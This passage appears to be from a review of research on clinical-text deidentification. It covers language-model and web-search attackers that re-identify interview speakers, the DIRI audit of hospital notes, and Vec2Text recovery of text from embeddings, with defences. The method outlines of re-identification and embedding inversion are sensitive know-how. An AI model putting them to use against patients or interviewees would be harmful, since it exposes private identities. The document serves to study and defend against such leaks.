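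In one experiment, Krčo and colleagues tested a method, similar to NN DeID, in which a language model repeatedly guesses personal details and rewrites the text to hide them. When they gave it the exact list of details to protect, the attack succeeded on only 2% of the plainly worded texts. When the list covered only five of the 15 kinds of detail, chosen at random, the rate rose to 44%. NN DeID may similarly depend on complete profiles.

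Attackers with web access do not need a list of candidates. Wen and Li (2026), in *AgentDoxx*, generated 822 interviews based on public information about real people and asked language models to identify the speakers. The five best set-ups, all with web search, identified 47% to 48%. Three models without web access identified 15% to 28% from memory, which makes what models memorize in pretraining a bigger concern than it was with the small encoders of 2022. Wen and Li also masked the named entities in a sample of interviews whose speakers the models had identified. At least one attacker still identified the speaker in 85.3% of them.

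Li, Wen and Li (2026), in *LLM Anonymization Against Agentic Re-identification*, tested AURA, a defence against attackers that search the web. From 1,250 real interviews published by the AI company Anthropic, they chose 53 in which an earlier web-search attack had found verifiable evidence of the speaker's identity, so the results do not apply to interviews in general. After redaction with Presidio, Microsoft's named entity tool, three web-search attackers identified the speakers in 26, 27 and 40 of the 53 interviews. After rewriting by the versions of AURA that adapt to each interview, they identified between 0 and 7. These versions preserved 72% to 76% of the information that Li and colleagues checked for, while Presidio preserved 95.6%.

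AURA runs its strong attacker, a model with web search, only once per interview, to list the kinds of detail that could identify the speaker. A cheaper model without web access then checks whether it can still infer those details as AURA masks and rewrites the text. Li and colleagues split the work this way because running a web search at every step would cost too much. NN DeID can run its attacker at every step because each check takes little compute. This lets it measure the effect of each mask directly, but only on an attacker that cannot look anything up. AURA is designed to protect against a much stronger attacker, but it does not run that attacker again on the finished text before release.

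## The authors' later work on hospital notes and text embeddings

The model that guides NN DeID can also check text that another program has redacted. In *DIRI*, Morris, Campion and colleagues (2024) used it this way on hospital notes. Morris and Zabih, who had both worked on the 2022 paper, did this study with other researchers at Cornell Tech and Weill Cornell Medicine.

DIRI, short for De-Identification/Re-Identification, tests existing deidentification tools and does not mask text itself. A hospital runs a tool on its notes, trains the reidentification model on part of the output, and counts how many patients the model identifies in the rest. This training lets the model learn what the tool tends to leave unmasked, an advantage the 2022 ensemble lacked. Morris and colleagues do not report how well the model does without this training, so the size of the advantage is unknown.

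### Testing three tools on hospital notes

The notes came from heart-failure patients at NewYork-Presbyterian/Weill Cornell Medical Center between 2008 and 2018. The original collection held 14.68 million reports on 21,311 patients, and the researchers selected one set of notes per patient. Each profile had up to 14 fields, including sex, date of birth, address, medical record number and the date of the note. The researchers used the same kind of bi-encoder as in 2022, with RoBERTa for notes and TAPAS for profiles, but it read up to 512 tokens instead of 128.

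The researchers tested three tools. Philter uses rules and word lists. BiLSTM-CRF is a neural tagger that other researchers developed for Dutch medical records. ClinicalBERT is a version of BERT for clinical text. The two neural tools give each word a confidence score, so the researchers could mask the most likely identifiers first and measure the effect of masking progressively more text. Philter gives no scores, so they masked its flagged words in random order, which may make it look worse when few words are masked.

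ClinicalBERT gave the best protection at every level of masking. The reidentification model identified about 90% of patients with almost no text masked, and about 40% once ClinicalBERT had masked 5%. With over 20% masked, it still identified over 9%, while random guessing among the several thousand candidates would have identified fewer than 0.1%.

About half of the correct matches in heavily masked notes came from quasi-identifiers. For example, the model identified one patient from age, sex and city alone, because nobody else in the database shared all three. Morris and colleagues do not explain the other half. Some of those notes may have contained ordinary identifiers that the tool missed and a better tagger could remove.

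### Why the 9% does not apply to ordinary notes

The researchers chose notes that would be easy to identify. At first they took the first note in each patient's file, and the model identified only 5% of patients. They then chose the notes that contained the most facts from the patient's profile, and let the model read more of each note:

| Notes selected | Tokens read | Patients identified (%) |
|---|---|---|
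| First note in the file | 128 | 5 |
| Most profile facts | 128 | 16 |
| Most profile facts in the first 256 tokens | 256 | 28.5 |
| Most profile facts in the first 512 tokens | 512 | 90.28 |

These figures describe the model during development, and at least the last two are for notes it had trained on. The selection of notes and the input length changed together, so the table does not show how much each contributed to the final increase. The 9% comes from unusually revealing notes, and the rate for a random sample would probably be lower.

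The collection held an average of 689 reports per patient. If a hospital released all of them, an attacker would need only one revealing report to identify a patient.

The model also made mistakes that a person would not. With little text masked, 10% to 30% of its matches were wrong, and about half of the wrongly matched notes still contained an address, birth date or medical record number. In the paper's three examples, the supposedly wrong profile has the same record number as the note. The authors altered the values for privacy, so it is unclear whether this made the record numbers match or the model had found the right patient under a second profile. If the errors are real, a better model could identify more than 9% of the same notes.

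### Setting a masking threshold

Suppose a hospital will release its notes only if the model identifies fewer than 1% of patients. It could mask the notes at several levels, train a model at each, and use the lowest level that meets the target. For the heart-failure notes and ClinicalBERT, that level would be above 20%.

Each training run took about 10 hours on one graphics card. To save time, Morris and colleagues suggest binary search, which tests the middle of the remaining range each time. If the hospital considered every whole percentage from 21% to 52%, binary search would take five runs, or about 50 hours, while testing all 32 levels would take about 320 hours. Binary search works only if more masking reliably lowers the reidentification rate.

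Raising the threshold could also remove a lot of harmless text, because ClinicalBERT scores words only by how much they look like identifiers. NN DeID might need less masking, but the DIRI study did not test it on the hospital notes. A hospital could also use DIRI to find the notes that reveal the most, then check them by hand or withhold them.

### What the audit can miss

DIRI needs a profile for every patient and tens of thousands of extra notes for training. Like the 2022 method, it misses identifying details that aren't in the profiles, such as a Social Security number that appears only in the note.

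The test counts a note as deidentified whenever the model's top match is not the right patient. Morris and colleagues question this rule with the example of a parent and child who have similar names and addresses. If the model matches the child's note to the parent, the note passes, even though it has led to the right family. The result also depends on the size of the database, since the model is more likely to pick the wrong patient when there are more to choose from.

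A hospital's own shorthand can also identify people. In *Institution-Specific LLM Prompting*, Palacios, Neeley and colleagues (2026) had large language models redact 100 pediatric oncology notes from Texas Children's Hospital. When the prompt listed only the 18 Safe Harbor categories, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 missed 211 identifiers, 61 of which were local terms such as the abbreviation "TCH" and the names of hospital buildings. Adding such terms to the prompt reduced the number of missed local terms to 13. The researchers wrote the new prompt after studying errors on the same notes, so it might help less on other notes.

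Human annotators had overlooked many local terms too. The language models flagged 414 apparent identifiers that were missing from the annotations, and an expert who checked 49 of them confirmed every one. Palacios and colleagues then corrected the annotations for the ten notes with the most disagreement. The basic prompt removed 84.7% of the identifiers in those notes when measured against the corrected annotations, compared with 97.2% against the original ones. This supports DIRI's premise that agreement with human annotations is an unreliable measure of privacy. Palacios and colleagues cite DIRI but leave testing against a reidentification model to future work.

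DIRI would probably miss some of these terms too. Its notes and profiles all come from one medical center, so the center's name cannot help the model tell patients apart. But someone who did not know where the notes came from could use the name to narrow the search.

### Recovering text from embeddings

Morris's other privacy research concerns text that a company stores as embeddings. Vector databases hold embeddings and find the ones closest to a query, so people can search documents by meaning. A customer can send the database only embeddings and keep the documents private. In *Text Embeddings Reveal (Almost) As Much As Text*, Morris, Kuleshov and colleagues (2023) tested how much of the text someone with access to the embeddings could recover. Rush, Morris's doctoral adviser, co-wrote this paper as well as the 2022 one.

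Let e be a stolen embedding and φ the encoder that produced it. The attacker looks for the text x whose embedding φ(x) is most similar to e, as measured by

cos(φ(x), e) = φ(x) · e / (|φ(x)| |e|).

This cosine similarity is 1 when the two embeddings point in exactly the same direction. There are far too many possible texts to try them all, so the method, Vec2Text, starts with a guess and improves it:

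1. A neural network writes a first guess based on e.
2. The encoder embeds the guess.
3. A second network takes the guess, its embedding, e, and the difference between the two embeddings, and writes a corrected text.
4. The corrected text becomes the new guess, and steps 2 and 3 repeat up to 50 times.

In one example, the original text introduces Nabo Gass, a German painter and glass artist born in Ebingen on 25 August 1954. The first guess had the right name but gave the birthplace as Erlangen and the date as 11 August 1974. The second had the right year, the third was correct except for a missing comma, and the fourth was exact. The attacker can tell when a guess is right without seeing the original, because a similarity of 1 almost certainly means the text is correct.

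The next table shows the percentage of texts that Vec2Text recovered exactly. GTR-base is an openly available encoder, and ada-002 is a commercial one from OpenAI. The last column shows the results with beam search, which keeps several candidate texts in each round.

| Encoder | Length in tokens | First guess | 50 rounds | 50 rounds with beam search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GTR-base | 32 | 0.0 | 40.6 | 92.0 |
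| ada-002 | about 32 | 0.0 | 14.8 | 60.9 |
| ada-002 | about 81 | 0.6 | 3.4 | 8.0 |

The well-known 92% rate of exact recovery therefore applies to texts of a sentence or two, with one encoder and the most thorough search. Exact recovery was rare for longer texts, although the reconstructions still contained most of the right words.

Morris and colleagues also tried Vec2Text on clinical notes from MIMIC-III, a research database of critical-care records. The public version contains no real names, so they used a copy to which other researchers had added fake ones. They cut each note to 32 tokens and kept only notes with at least one name. Vec2Text recovered 94% of first names, 95% of last names and 89% of full names, although it reproduced only 26% of the notes exactly. Without the correction rounds, it recovered 11% of full names.

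Hospital notes reconstructed from their embeddings often kept the medical information intact even when they contained mistakes. One reconstruction changed the surname Arntson to Arpson but correctly described the patient as an intubated infant. Specific medical terms were harder to recover than common words such as "arrived" or "transferred".

### Newer encoders and defences

Seputis, Langerak and colleagues (2025) reproduced the main results, with small differences, in *Rethinking the Privacy of Text Embeddings*. They used the inversion models that Morris and colleagues had released instead of repeating the training. They also recovered some passwords, which have little meaning for an encoder to capture, and confirmed that the method does worse on some text lengths than others.

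Elaasar and Lopes (2026), in *How Much Do Modern Embeddings Reveal?*, trained Vec2Text for two newer commercial encoders, OpenAI's text-embedding-3-small and Mistral's mistral-embed. They tested it on texts of 60 to 80 characters, with 800 of each kind, and counted a reconstruction as exact if it differed only in capitalization or surrounding spaces. The percentages of exact reconstructions included:

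| Encoder | Health-related prompts | General prompts | Wikipedia passages |
|---|---|---|---|
| GTR-base | 14.8 | 11.1 | 9.0 |
| text-embedding-3-small | 47.4 | 24.5 | 14.4 |
| mistral-embed | 31.6 | 18.5 | 9.9 |

Elaasar and Lopes used at most five correction rounds and no beam search, and under those conditions GTR-base also scored far below 92%, so these lower figures do not mean that newer encoders are safer. The health-related texts were prompts for a language model, often with stock phrases such as "What are the symptoms of", so the 47.4% is not a rate for patient records. The study did not measure how many names the attack recovered.

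Vec2Text requires the attacker to know the encoder and be able to run it, a limitation that critics pointed out. In *Harnessing the Universal Geometry of Embeddings* (2025), Jha, Zhang, Morris and colleagues removed this requirement by learning to translate embeddings from an unknown encoder into those of a known one, without any matching pairs. Using a language model as the judge, they found that for some pairs of encoders the reconstructed text revealed information about up to 80% of emails in a sample of 50. The reconstructions were imperfect, and the translation needed tens of thousands of embeddings to work well.

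One defence is to add random noise to the embeddings. In tests by Morris and colleagues, a small amount reduced search quality by about 2% but cut the reconstruction score to 13% of its original value. However, the inversion models had trained on embeddings without noise, and an attacker could train on noisy ones. Noise can also fail to hide particular facts. In an example using a MIMIC-III note, *Concept-Aware Privacy Mechanisms for Defending Embedding Inversion Attacks* (2026) reports that two existing noise methods leaked sensitive information at a weaker setting, while the paper's method, SPARSE, protected it. Seputis and colleagues found that storing the numbers in embeddings less precisely also helped defend against inversion.

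### How the inversion work relates to deidentification

Morris described the origin of the inversion project in a 2025 interview on the Latent Space podcast, *Information Theory for Language Models*. Rush had turned down several proposals before approving this one. Vector database companies were growing quickly, and Morris wanted to know what their customers revealed by sending embeddings instead of text.

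Morris also reasoned that an embedding can hold much more information than a short text contains. An OpenAI embedding of 1,536 numbers, at 16 bits each, holds about 3 kilobytes. Morris put the figure at about 20 kilobytes, apparently by mistake, but the argument still holds because 32 tokens of English take up only about 130 bytes. The argument does not apply to long documents, and Morris agreed that nobody could recover a whole book from an embedding of 500 numbers.

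Morris's only mention of text deidentification in the interview was a passing remark about anonymizing the data used to train language models. The paper list on Latent Space's episode page includes neither the 2022 paper nor DIRI, and the Vec2Text paper does not cite the 2022 paper. The deidentification work came first, but there is no sign that it led to the inversion work.

NN DeID and Vec2Text both change a text step by step and use an encoder to check each version. NN DeID masks words until the document's embedding no longer matches the right profile well enough, while Vec2Text rewrites a guess until its embedding matches a stolen embedding. Medical records are an important application of both methods.

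Together, the two lines of work suggest that hospitals should redact notes before embedding them. None of these studies tested this approach, but an embedding cannot store a name that was never in the text. An attacker who inverted the embedding could recover at most the redacted note, and would then have to identify the patient from the remaining quasi-identifiers. DIRI shows that this is sometimes possible, so the embeddings would still need protection. Elaasar and Lopes recommend giving stored embeddings the same access controls as their source text.
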